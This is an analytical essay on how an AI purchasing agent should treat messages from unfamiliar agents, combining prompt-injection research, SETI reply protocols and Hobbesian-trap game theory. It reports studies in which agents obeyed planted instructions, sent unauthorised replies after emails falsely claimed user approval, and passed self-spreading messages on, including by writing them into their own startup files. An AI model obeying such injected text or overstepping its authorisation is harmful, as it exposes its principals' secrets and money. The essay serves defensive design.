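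In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested buying agents, which are more like the bicycle company's. The agents chose among simulated restaurants or contractors, some of which had planted instructions in their descriptions. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the manipulator, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent almost none. The two small models also paid more to businesses that made up awards or customer reviews.

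Newer models do much better on standard tests. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. (OpenAI has nevertheless admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.)

The risk of reading a stranger's messages depends heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A stranger's agent can easily send 200 messages, so the bicycle company should also limit how many it reads from any one sender.

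Attackers that adapt are even harder to resist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to an assistant running on the same model, whose user had not authorised any replies. Unoptimised emails got a reply in under 1% of cases. When the attacker could revise its email up to 15 times in each of three runs, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, most often by making it seem that the user had already agreed. The same emails worked 63% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 93% on Gemini 3 Pro. The attacker could read the assistant's standing instructions, which a stranger normally cannot, and the only harm was an unwanted reply. Even so, a low score against a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that an agent is safe from an attacker that keeps revising its messages.

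First encounters are also riskier than later ones. In another of their experiments, a user allowed an agent to handle certain requests from one sender, and the sender then asked for something outside that permission. With no earlier exchanges, GPT-5.4 complied 36% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 30% of the time. After one to ten legitimate requests, the rates fell to 25% and 7%, presumably because those requests showed what the user had meant to allow.

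All these percentages are rough. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed attacks many times and found that a single test run disagreed with a rerun up to 35% of the time. They also found that a model that reasons before acting often decides whether to obey the attacker only during that reasoning.

A failed attack may also leave no trace. In *Where You Inject Matters* (2026), GPT-4o ignored the planted text in 81% of failed attacks and explicitly refused in under 1%, while GPT-5.4 refused in 33%. An attempted injection is strong evidence that the stranger is hostile, and a purchasing agent that ignores it without reporting it loses that evidence.

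### From one agent to the next

Planted text can also include instructions to pass it on. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, let pairs of agents meet briefly, then erased their conversations and kept only the agents' own files. They used a language model to improve self-spreading messages over many rounds. The best messages passed from an infected agent to the next in roughly half of meetings. At that rate, the infection grows if each carrier meets more than two others.

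In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), agents read one another's shared files, and those infected early passed the infection to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. Most infected agents infected nobody, while the 20% that spread it most caused 69% of the transmissions. Some models are far more resistant than others, but more capable models aren't reliably more resistant. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune to messages that asked for a concrete action, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

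People have tried this on Moltbook. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) classified 12.8% of 370,737 early posts as containing adversarial content, and *When Agents Talk* describes campaigns that bypassed the site's checks to post planted instructions in bulk. Yet Papadopoulos and colleagues found no sign of very successful spread there. On their own copy of the site, other posts diluted the message, and agents were warier of posts than of direct messages. This is only limited reassurance for the bicycle company, because a supplier's offer arrives as a direct message.

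### What the defences cost

The easiest defence is to tell the model to treat everything from outside as information, never as instructions. Developers also mark outside text and train models to give it less weight. According to the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), this reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas to agents' standing instructions, the agents became almost totally immune to such ideas, even in messages developed to overcome the warning.

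But training can backfire. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared an open Llama model with a version trained to resist prompt injection. When the user had asked only for a summary and an email falsely claimed authority, the trained version sent an unauthorised reply 88% of the time, compared with 54% for the original. In a separate test, the trained version reported fewer suspicious emails (55% compared with 90%).

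For the purchasing agent, a strict rule would also block harmless requests, such as a supplier asking it to use an order form. The rule would not stop lies, because a claim like "your manager has approved this" is information rather than an instruction. Filters that scan messages for attacks do not catch such lies either. Two of Meta's filters did about as well as chance at telling emails with false claims of authority from neutral ones.

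A stricter design divides the work between two models. The first reads the supplier's message but cannot act. It fills in a form with the part number, price, quantity and delivery date, and the harness checks that each entry has the right format. The second model can place orders but sees only the form, so commands hidden in the message never reach it. A truthful warning that the alloy cracks in frost doesn't reach it either, unless the form has a field for it. A field for free comments would let commands through again. The supplier can still state a false price or trick the first model into copying the wrong one.

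Limited permissions help when the model does obey a stranger. Besides keeping the drawings and large payments out of reach, the company should prevent the agent from rewriting its own standing instructions. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents that copied the planted message into the file the harness loads at every start infected the next agent in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that stored it elsewhere. The drawback is that a person has to update the instructions when the agent learns something useful. Permissions also don't prevent bad decisions within their limits, so the agent could still buy useless brackets at $4.19.

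Human approval covers some of those decisions, and Bansal and colleagues see a case for it in high-stakes transactions. Even just telling the model that it needs approval helps. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents messages that combined an authorised task with an unauthorised request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 34%. When the principal said that outside messages needed sign-off, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for GPT-5.4. A harness that held back every such message would have stopped the remaining 12% too.

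Approval takes time, and an employee who must approve hundreds of messages a day will soon stop reading them. Approval also fails if the employee sees only the agent's summary, which the stranger's text may have shaped. The purchasing manager should therefore see the supplier's original offer next to the order. Even then, a good liar can fool the manager, much as Hippke and Learned's imprisoned AI might win over its guard.

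Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove a limit similar to the one Hippke and Learned argue for. Suppose an agent receives a message that the purchasing manager has approved a supplier's new bank account, and it cannot check this. The agent sees the same text whether the claim is true or false, so it must pay with the same probability *q* in both cases. It then blocks an honest payment with probability 1 − *q* and pays a swindler with probability *q*, so lowering one error rate raises the other by the same amount.

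The proof applies only to claims that the agent cannot check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect such claims to become more common as agents work with less supervision. But the purchasing agent can ask its manager about the bank account, and it has time to do so, because the company doesn't have to pay a new supplier on the day the supplier first writes.

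## What should an agent do before it replies?

Astronomers have agreed on what to do before answering a signal from another civilisation, and AI developers have published rules on how their models should treat strangers. The two sets of rules differ most on whether to consult others before replying.

### What astronomers have agreed

The International Academy of Astronautics adopted the first SETI post-detection protocol in 1989. According to *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025), the academy's SETI committee drafted a second document on whether and how to reply in 1995, and the academy took both to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space in 2000. The SETI committee streamlined the 1989 text in 2010. By 2022 it wanted a new version, because the 2010 one dealt mainly with radio signals and predated today's social media and AI.

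The committee approved the replacement in a vote that ended in January 2026. The majority was very large, according to Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2026) in *A new version of the SETI protocols*. The academy's trustees then adopted the replacement, which is dated 1 June 2026. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) says in a press release that the update involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners, but Garrett and colleagues report that they invited more than 350 people to comment on the August 2025 draft and that only 30 filled in the main questionnaire.

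Under the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), researchers who think they have found a signal should first try to authenticate it. Ideally, several facilities and more than one organisation observe it independently, using different instruments and methods. The researchers need not disclose this work until they have confirmed the discovery, but should label anything speculative or unconfirmed as such. They should keep tamper-proof records and store the data in at least two places. Once the investigators agree that the signal is real, they should promptly tell the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General.

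The rule on answering reads, "Pending the outcome of such consultations, no reply should be sent." The consultations are international and held through the UN and other broadly representative bodies. Garrett and colleagues' October 2024 draft of this clause was stricter than the 2010 text, their next draft offered a milder alternative, and the present sentence appeared in September 2025.

The Declaration leaves the procedure for the consultations to a separate agreement. Nobody has written that procedure yet, though the committee drafted its first principles on replying 31 years ago. Michael Garrett, the committee's chair, told Cooper (2026), in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*, that the committee would surely advise against replying. But he doubts that scientists are better placed than anyone else to decide.

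Cooper points out that the Declaration has no legal force, and Garrett and colleagues decided against asking organisations to sign it. They regard it as the shared responsibility of SETI researchers. Yet Garrett thinks the discoverer will probably be an astronomer who was looking for something else and may never have heard of the rules.

The new Declaration sets METI aside in a footnote, so it does not meet Gertz's demand that the same rule cover people who transmit without having detected a signal. The omission probably has more to do with the long quarrel over METI than with any difference in risk.

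### The same steps for a purchasing agent

The academy wrote its rules for astronomers, so applying them to the bicycle company is an inference. Most of the steps carry over, but some need changes.

When the agent checks a supplier, the independence of the checks matters more than their number. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.8 that the stranger is friendly, then finds a convincing website and a directory entry. Every real supplier has both. Half of all swindlers have both and the other half have neither, because a swindler who fakes one also fakes the other. Together, the two findings raise the probability to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 0.89. If the agent treats them as independent evidence, it applies the factor of 0.5 twice and gets 0.94, just enough to make disclosing the drawings look like the best move. It would be better to check for an entry in an official company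 register and call the telephone number given there, because a swindler can't control either as easily.

Verification also serves a different purpose in each case. Astronomers want to know whether a sender exists. The purchasing agent already knows that somebody sent the email and wants to know what they intend. A company can be real, registered and dishonest, so even perfect verification of its identity leaves some doubt about its type.

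Labelling speculation is simple, but an agent can easily forget to do it. If the agent tells its manager that "a bracket manufacturer offers $3.50", it presents the stranger's claim as fact. It should say that an unknown sender claiming to be a bracket manufacturer offers $3.50. The label matters even more in the agent's own notes, because in a later session it may read them without the original email.

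As for records, the harness should keep them. An agent that a stranger has manipulated could otherwise change the notes that would reveal it.

The rules on reporting need the most changes. Astronomers may keep quiet about a possible signal because a false alarm would mislead the public, but an early suspicion is useful to the purchasing manager even if it turns out to be wrong.

Once a detection is certain, the Declaration also calls for a public report that includes any information the signal contained. If Hippke and Learned are right that a message could be dangerous to run, publishing its contents is risky. An agent would make a similar mistake if it forwarded a hostile email word for word to the company's other agents, which would then read the same planted instructions. A short description of the email is enough for them.

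### What developers tell their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of how they should behave. It discusses "non-principal agents", meaning AI agents in a conversation that are not Claude's principals. Its example is a negotiation in which two agents act for different people. The other agent may be another copy of Claude, but that gives it no extra authority.

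Claude should be courteous to an unfamiliar agent as long as the agent is courteous too. It does not have to follow the agent's instructions, and it can become suspicious if the agent is clearly adversarial or acting with ill intent. Claude should treat instructions in emails, documents and search results as information. If an email contains an order, Claude should consider that fact when deciding what its principal would want.

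Courtesy carries little risk, because an agent can thank a stranger for an offer without revealing anything. The advice on suspicion is less useful, because a competent swindler keeps its ill intent from becoming clear. Askell and colleagues present this advice as an example, so it does not forbid earlier suspicion. Another of their rules would help more. Claude should be warier of unverified text attributed to someone with authority if the text would loosen its restrictions than if it would tighten them. By the same logic, the purchasing agent can safely obey an unverified email that tells it not to send drawings, but not one that says the manager has approved sending them.

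OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks sources of instructions in a "chain of command". Tool outputs and quoted or untrusted text come last and have no authority by default. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a model may sometimes treat a tool's output as having implicit authority if this fits what the user wants and has no unintended side effects. That would let the purchasing agent use a supplier's order form. OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* in December 2025 and August 2026, but the announced changes mostly concern teenagers and how models handle false premises, not other agents.

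Before an OpenAI model starts a long task, it should have an agreed "scope of autonomy" that sets out which sub-goals it may pursue, which side effects (such as sending an email) are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. Each scope must also include a timer, and when the timer runs out, the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. The model should also judge whether a counterparty is trustworthy. OpenAI treats a request for information that the task does not require as a warning sign. Hacking and deception need explicit authorisation, so an agent may not hack or deceive a stranger on its own initiative.

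Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). It is meant to guide the models that Microsoft develops from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft puts human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). If the bicycle company's manager is on holiday and nobody else can approve sending the drawings, an agent built on such a model would have to let the cheap offer lapse. OpenAI's rule has the same effect, because a model may not leave its scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest.

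Developers, unlike academics, can train their rules into the models, but the training is imperfect. Askell and colleagues say Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. A developer's rules also apply only to its own models, so the bicycle company cannot assume that a stranger's agent follows any of them.

### Where the two sets of rules differ

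| Question | Astronomers | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| What should one check first? | Whether the signal is real, with the help of other organisations | OpenAI: whether the counterparty is trustworthy and where an instruction came from |
| What if the message contains instructions? | No rule | Askell and colleagues: treat them as information. OpenAI: they have no authority by default |
| What should one record? | All data, in tamper-proof form and in at least two places | OpenAI: the agreed scope and the actions taken |
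| Whom should one tell? | The public, scientists and the UN, after confirmation | OpenAI: the user, if an instruction looks suspicious or the task would exceed the scope |
| May one reply? | Not before international consultations | Askell and colleagues: yes, courteously. OpenAI: yes, within the scope |
| May one write first? | The Declaration leaves this aside | OpenAI: only if the user's instructions call for it |
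| How should one treat a hostile sender? | No rule | Askell and colleagues: suspicion is permissible. OpenAI: no hacking or deception without authorisation |
| What if nobody can give permission? | Stay silent | OpenAI: stay within the scope. Microsoft's draft: fail the task |

The astronomers' rules are strict about replying but barely cover the message itself. The developers' rules are mostly about handling the message safely, with little on replying, which makes sense given how easily a message can manipulate a language model. But they don't settle several of the bicycle company's decisions.

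One question is who may open contact. Anthropic's passage on non-principal agents covers agents already in the conversation, so it does not settle whether Claude may write to an unfamiliar agent first. OpenAI gives a clearer example, in which a user has trouble with a colleague and the model may suggest what to say but must never message the colleague on its own. The purchasing agent may therefore contact new suppliers if its manager has told it to find some. It is less clear whether it may do so if the manager has only told it to keep costs down.

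Before replying, the agent should also know what it may disclose. OpenAI's warning about unnecessary information applies when the bracket supplier asks what the company pays now, because the supplier can make an offer without knowing that. But the supplier needs the drawings to quote for the part, so the warning doesn't cover them, even though they may be more valuable than the current price.

The rules also do not specify when the agent must tell a human about an encounter. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article that ends with a request to search the user's email and forward private data. The model should point out the request and ask whether the user wants it carried out. But a polite stranger who asks ordinary questions would not prompt such a warning, so whether the manager hears about that stranger depends on the scope.

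OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form with fields for permitted tools, an end time, a maximum cost and limits on how the agent uses its tools. The form has no separate fields for whom the agent may contact or what it may tell them. Users can write both into the free-text field, but most probably won't think to. A company that lets its agents talk to unfamiliar agents should add these two fields.

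Askell and colleagues at Anthropic generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, but they think rules are better when errors are very costly, when an individual's judgement may not be robust enough, and when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Sending secrets to an unfamiliar agent meets all three conditions. A company cannot take back drawings its agent has sent, attackers who keep revising their messages often get their way, and a stranger who knows that the agent decides case by case has a reason to keep trying. By their test, disclosure calls for a firm rule. The principal is in the best position to write it, because a developer cannot know which of a company's figures are secret.

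### Thousands of strangers a day

An agent that hears from many strangers can't get its manager's approval before replying to each one. That would be the simplest firm rule, and it is the astronomers' own with the manager in place of the UN, but the manager wouldn't have time to apply it. If 2,000 strangers wrote each day and the manager spent two minutes on each, one day's messages would take 67 hours. Anyone could also silence the agent by flooding it with messages, because honest suppliers would have to wait in the same queue.

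Astronomers lose almost nothing by consulting others before they reply to an extraterrestrial signal. A civilisation 100 light-years away waits at least 200 years for an answer, so a five-year consultation makes the wait only 2.5% longer. But on Moltbook, the first comment on a post typically arrives within a minute, and a one-hour consultation would take about 65 times as long as that. During that hour, a supplier with a limited stock of brackets may sell them to someone else's agent.

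This objection is a good reason not to ask every time, but the agent should still ask sometimes. In the bracket example, let *p* again be the probability that the stranger is friendly, and suppose the manager can always tell whether it is. An agent that asks can disclose everything to friendly strangers and ignore hostile ones, which earns $20,000*p* on average. Giving everyone a minimal answer without asking earns $15,000*p* − $5,000(1 − *p*). Asking is therefore worth $5,000 more whatever the value of *p*, because full disclosure to a friendly stranger earns an extra $5,000 and ignoring a hostile one avoids a $5,000 loss.

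Consulting a manager about the order is worth $5,000, far more than a few minutes of the manager's time. If the order and all its payoffs were a thousand times smaller, the consultation would be worth only $5, but the manager's time would cost the same. The company should therefore have the agent consult a manager about large orders and decide on small ones itself.

Managers also make mistakes. If the manager takes a hostile stranger for a friendly one with probability *m*, the consultation is worth

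5,000 − 80,000*m*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.8, this becomes negative once *m* exceeds about 31%. If the manager approves everything without reading it, *m* is 1, and the company ends up $11,000 worse off per stranger than if the agent had given the minimal answer without asking. OpenAI warns that constant requests to confirm trivial actions could teach users to approve everything, so an agent that asks less often may get better answers.

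The timing of the consultation also matters. Astronomers have to consult before any reply, because even a greeting could reveal where Earth is. The purchasing agent can send a minimal answer at once and consult only before it discloses anything. Answering first costs $5,000 for each hostile stranger, or $1,000 per stranger on average when *p* is 0.8. It is still the better policy if silence would drive away more than about 6% of real suppliers. Most agents should therefore be allowed to reply first, but should consult before they disclose anything.

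The manager would still get too many requests if they had to judge each disclosure separately. A scope of autonomy lets them settle most of these decisions in advance, by category. The bicycle company might decide that its agent may confirm receipt and ask technical questions of anyone, and may give the approximate yearly volume to any supplier in the official register. The agent must ask before it sends drawings, reveals what the company pays now, makes a first payment, or does anything that fits no category.

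Similar lists are already in use. Microsoft's *Application card* for Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, says that sensitive actions need the user's explicit approval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends requiring approval before an agent makes payments, uses credentials, exports data, changes access rights or performs destructive operations.

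TechRepublic's categories are based on what the agent is about to do rather than on what kind of stranger it is dealing with. This is a good choice because the harness can check the agent's actions much more reliably than the stranger's character. It can detect that an email has an attachment or that a payment exceeds $500, but a judgement that the stranger seems honest comes from the model, which the stranger may have manipulated.

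The harness cannot easily recognise a secret that the agent states in its own words. A rule against attaching the price list does not stop the agent from writing that the company pays "about four dollars" per bracket. A stranger can also ask for a secret in pieces, each of which falls into a permitted category. If it asks for the monthly volume of brackets and then for the yearly spending on them, it can work out the price. The company therefore needs to classify combinations of facts as well as single facts, and it will not think of every combination.

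The manager can look for the ones it missed by reading a random sample of finished exchanges from the harness's records. Suppose the agent makes some mistake in 1% of its 2,000 daily exchanges, and the manager reads 20 of them each day. The chance of seeing the mistake is about 18% on the first day and 87% within ten days, but by then the agent has made it about 200 times. That is tolerable if the mistake is revealing the approximate volume, but not if it is sending the drawings, so the manager has to decide whether to release drawings before the agent sends them.

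## How can two agents that prefer peace end up in conflict?

The bicycle company's manager can decide in advance what the purchasing agent may disclose, but it is harder to decide what the agent should do when it suspects that a stranger is about to harm it. Two agents that would both rather trade can still attack each other because each fears that the other will attack first. This is called a Hobbesian trap, after the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a government would live in a war of all against all.

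### Striking out of fear

Suppose the purchasing agent and a bracket supplier's agent meet on an online marketplace that suspends any account as soon as somebody reports it for fraud. Each agent can hold off, which means that it carries on negotiating, or strike by reporting the other. Both are friendly, but neither knows this about the other. The first number in each cell is the purchasing agent's payoff:

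| | Supplier's agent holds off | Supplier's agent strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent holds off | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Purchasing agent strikes | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both agents do best if they trade. If only one strikes, it loses the deal but stays safe, while the other loses its account. If both strike, the marketplace investigates both, but each suffers less than it would if only the other had struck.

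Let *s* be the probability that the other agent strikes. Holding off is worth 4(1 − *s*) on average, and striking is worth 3(1 − *s*) + 2*s*, which simplifies to 3 − *s*. Holding off is therefore better only if *s* is below 1/3.

Now suppose that 20% of strangers are hostile and always strike. If every friendly agent holds off, *s* is 0.2, and holding off pays 3.2 compared with 2.8 for striking. If a share *f* of friendly agents strike from fear, *s* rises to 0.2 + 0.8*f*, which passes 1/3 when *f* passes 1/6. A friendly agent therefore strikes once it expects more than one in six friendly agents to strike from fear. If all friendly agents expect this, they all strike and get 2 each instead of an average of 3.2. Their expectation is then correct, and no single agent could have done better by holding off.

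So the friendly agents have two equilibria, one in which they all hold off and one in which they all strike. The peaceful one is better for them, but striking is safer for an agent that has no idea what to expect. If *s* is 1/2, holding off is worth 2 and striking is worth 2.5. Game theorists call an equilibrium of a game like the one in the table risk-dominant if its action is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to do either thing. Here mutual striking is risk-dominant, because an agent loses 1 by mistakenly striking a peaceful agent (3 instead of 4) but loses 2 by trusting an aggressor (0 instead of 2).

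Risk dominance shows how easily doubt can break a peace. It doesn't show that two doubtful agents will fight, because few agents have reason to expect half of the strangers they meet to attack. An operator that estimates *s* at 5% from its records should have its agent hold off, even though striking is risk-dominant.

### Does fear multiply?

The economist Thomas Schelling first worked out the argument in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), using the case of two nuclear powers. He asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow by rational calculation alone, as each side came to fear the other's fear. In one example, a householder meets an armed burglar downstairs at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because the other might, or because the other might expect him to.

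*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) gives a less alarming answer than many later retellings of its argument. In its model, each side has a known probability of attacking when it should not, through error, irrationality or a hidden taste for war. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being the victim −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. If the probability is 0.2 on both sides, the value of peace falls to 0.64, but both can see that this is still the best they can get, so they hold off. If it exceeds 0.5 on either side, both attack at once. There is no intermediate outcome, and fear of the other side's fear does not make an attack more likely.

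The corresponding limit in the marketplace table is 1/3, so a hostile share of 20% is not enough to make two friendly agents fight, as long as both know the figure and each trusts the other to draw the same conclusion. Schelling does find a spiral when people shoot out of nervousness rather than calculation, because each person's nervousness makes the other more nervous. Experiments are needed to find out whether distrust between language models works more like calculation or like nervousness.

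Agents that prefer peace can also end up fighting because each fears that the other will strike. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) models agents that differ in how reluctant they are to strike, where each knows only its own reluctance. Suppose, for illustration, that striking an unsuspecting agent gains 1, being struck while holding off loses 10, and striking also costs the striker something between 0 and 9, with every value equally likely. One agent in nine has a cost below 1 and strikes whatever it expects the other to do. Agents with costs between 1 and 2 would leave a peaceful stranger alone, but a one-in-nine chance of meeting an aggressor is enough to make them strike too. That gives agents with costs up to 3 a reason to strike, and after eight such rounds every agent strikes. Peace is therefore not an equilibrium, although eight agents in nine would prefer it.

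The spiral stops when some agents would never strike, even if they were sure of being attacked. If costs run from 0 to 12 instead, one agent in six is in this group because its cost is above 10, and the spiral ends with a third of all agents striking. If costs run up to 18, 44% of agents would never strike, and only 11% end up striking.

AI developers could create such a group. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, for example, forbids the company's models from hacking or deceiving without explicit authorisation. Agents that follow this rule would also calm the others, but only if the others know that such agents are common and cannot easily be instructed to break it.

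Baliga and Sjöström also give a historical example of the fear. Russia mobilised its army in July 1914 partly because its officers thought a European war was inevitable and feared losing it "before we had time to unsheath our sword". Germany's plans required it to defeat France before Russia was ready, so Russia's mobilisation led Germany to attack France, although neither Russia nor Germany had made a demand on the other that was worth a war.

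### Talking it over

The usual way out of the trap is to talk. Schelling points out that if the two sides could check each other's understanding, they could informally agree to hold off, and neither would have a reason to cheat. Baliga and Sjöström prove that in their own game, even messages with no direct effect on payoffs can bring the chance of peace close to 100%, as long as agents that always want to strike are rare.

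In the proof's equilibrium, fairly tough agents announce that they are hawks, because above all they want to know what the other side will do. Peaceful agents announce that they are doves, and so do the few real aggressors, which hope to catch another agent off guard. This leaves the fairly tough agents out of the group that claims to be peaceful, and the spiral can't spread without them. A peaceful agent that hears "dove" therefore accepts the small risk that it has met an aggressor. If aggressors are common, no message can persuade it to take that risk.

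*Sheep in Sheep's Clothing*, a 1997 article by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, argues that states that only want security do not fight each other, because they can recognise one another by their open politics or by acts that an aggressor would be unwilling to take. If so, most wars need at least one side that really wants something from the other. The argument is persuasive for states that have watched each other for decades, but agents meeting for the first time have no such record, and their instructions are usually secret. The stranger may run on the same model as the purchasing agent, but the purchasing agent can infer little about its intentions from this, because a swindler can rent that model too.

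Even communication may fail between civilisations. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, start from the view in the philosophy of language that words get their meaning from how people use them. A linguist can learn an unknown language by living among its speakers, pointing at things and watching how they react. Two civilisations that exchange radio signals over many light-years cannot do this, so neither could understand the other's signals, including a message such as "we come in peace".

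That removes the way out, and Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that contact might end in mutual destruction. They apply a Cold War game, in which war is the risk-dominant equilibrium, to first contact, where attacking first becomes the risk-dominant strategy. They add that it "might be premature" to conclude that humanity ought to attack first. They also consider it dangerous to publicise a civilisation's location, because anyone who knows the location could contact it.

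The philosopher's argument about meaning is stronger than the step from it to war. Mutual striking is risk-dominant only for some payoffs, and nobody knows the payoffs of meeting aliens. Universe Today's *First Contact Could Turn Out Well for Humanity* reports a reply by Steven Firth, who blames the trap on excessive caution. Firth expects another civilisation to know how much both sides could gain and to have learned to cooperate, since technology requires it. The trap does not depend on caution, because in the marketplace table even an agent that cares only about its average payoff strikes when *s* is above 1/3. But Firth is right that the size of the gains matters. If peace were worth 8 instead of 4, holding off would be better whenever *s* was below 5/7.

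The argument from translation fails for AI agents because they share human languages. They still have to decide whether to believe a stranger that promises peace. But some defences against prompt injection would bring back the translation problem. If the model that makes the decisions sees only a filled-in form, no reassurance from the stranger reaches it, and the two agents are almost as cut off as two civilisations.

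### Guessing what the other expects

*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) turns Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis's argument into a computer simulation. Two civilisations develop at different speeds, and each can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack destroys its target if the target is weaker. The penalty for being destroyed is 1. The penalty for attacking is 0 for a "selfish" civilisation and 0.1 for one with moral scruples.

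The most telling experiments concern a strong civilisation that fears a weaker one will overtake it. A selfish civilisation in this position attacked practically every time. For one with scruples, the result depended on how it imagined the other:

| What the strong civilisation assumes about the weaker one | How often it attacks |
|---|---|
| It acts at random | More often, the surer the strong one is of being overtaken |
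| It reasons, and certainly has scruples | Never |
| It reasons, and is equally likely to be selfish or to have scruples | 14% to 23% of the time when the strong one is surest of being overtaken |

In these results, reasoning about another's reasoning first made the attacks disappear, although the title suggests that it makes the trap worse. The strong civilisation worked out that a rival with scruples would gain nothing by attacking it later, even if the rival became the stronger side. Attacks came back only when the strong civilisation was unsure of the rival's intentions. In that case reasoning does increase the fear, because the strong civilisation can also work out what a selfish rival would do once it was ahead.

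The margins of error are almost 25 percentage points, so the exact rates are unreliable. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the strong civilisation attacked in all four settings where it was surest of being overtaken, and in none when it knew the rival's intentions. Doubt about intentions also made the weaker side hide more often, in 31% to 50% of cases compared with at most 8% when intentions were known.

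Some of the simulation's assumptions suit AI agents better than civilisations. Kuusela and Roy assume that attacks arrive instantly and that everyone knows where the others are, which is implausible between stars but fairly accurate for agents in a public directory. Agents are a worse fit for the assumptions that the two sides cannot communicate and that the stronger one can destroy the weaker completely. A supplier's agent may well switch to a better model next month, but that gives the bicycle company little reason to fear destruction.

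The simulation also contains only two civilisations, and each knows about the other. Kuusela and Roy suggest further work on games in which no player is sure who else is playing.

### Agents that nobody has noticed

The best-known argument for striking first comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), in which civilisations hide from one another like hunters in a forest at night, and any that detects another destroys it at once. *Dark Forest Theory* (Ou, 2026) formally states the conditions behind this argument. No institution can enforce agreements or punish attackers, and no civilisation can verify another's intentions. The novel adds a "chain of suspicion", in which each side doubts what the other believes about it, and a "technological explosion", in which a weak civilisation may suddenly become a strong one. Ou shows that the conclusion can fail if any one of the conditions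 is missing. The condition about institutions is partly false for the bicycle company, which can sue a supplier it can identify.

Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, think a crowded universe would make first contact safer. If civilisations were rare, humanity would be very unlikely to find one nearby, so finding one suggests there are many more. Suppose it seemed equally likely beforehand that civilisations are rare or common, and that the chance of having a detectable neighbour is 1% if they are rare and 50% if they are common. After a detection, the probability that they are common is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.01), or about 98%. Yet none of these civilisations has attacked Earth. Jebari and Asker infer that something may be preventing attacks, and that if each side assumes the other is unlikely to attack, fear won't drive either to attack first.

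The inference from one neighbour to many is sound, but the inference from many neighbours to safety is weaker, because a civilisation that others had already destroyed would not be around to make the argument. Earth may also have been safe only because nobody has noticed it, and that protection would end with contact. For AI agents, the first inference is trivial, since anyone can see that there are thousands of others. The second is easier to check than it is for aliens, because an operator can count how often strangers have tried to harm its agent and find out whether the marketplace or the law stopped them.

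Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, asks how far any answer based on two parties can survive the presence of agents that neither has observed. Dam has civilisations in mind but also mentions open networks of autonomous agents. Of the sixteen earlier treatments that Dam examined, ten assume that everybody knows all the players. (Dam did not pick the sixteen systematically, so the count says little about the field as a whole.)

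In Dam's model, an agent has found a neighbour near enough to respond in the next step. The agent chooses to strike the neighbour, collaborate with it or do neither, and keeps to that choice for a first step and *n* later ones. It wants to survive for as many steps as possible. If nobody attacks it in a given step, it survives that step with probability *a*, which a willing partner can raise. Agents it has not observed may attack it, help it or strike its neighbour, possibly in response to its choice.

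Dam first leaves these unobserved agents out. One choice then gives the agent more expected steps than another, and the difference is *m*. Now suppose that the unobserved agents do whatever is worst for the better choice. They eliminate the neighbour immediately, attack our agent if it made that choice, and protect it if it made the other one. The other choice then turns out to be better by almost *a*(*n* − 1) steps. If the agent gives a probability *w* to unobserved agents doing anything at all, the original choice is sure to remain the better one on average only if (1 − *w*)*m* is at least *wa*(*n* − 1), which means that

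*w* ≤ *m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1)).

Above this threshold, there is always some belief about the unobserved agents that reverses the choice. Since *m* is always smaller than *a*(*n* − 1), the threshold is below one half.

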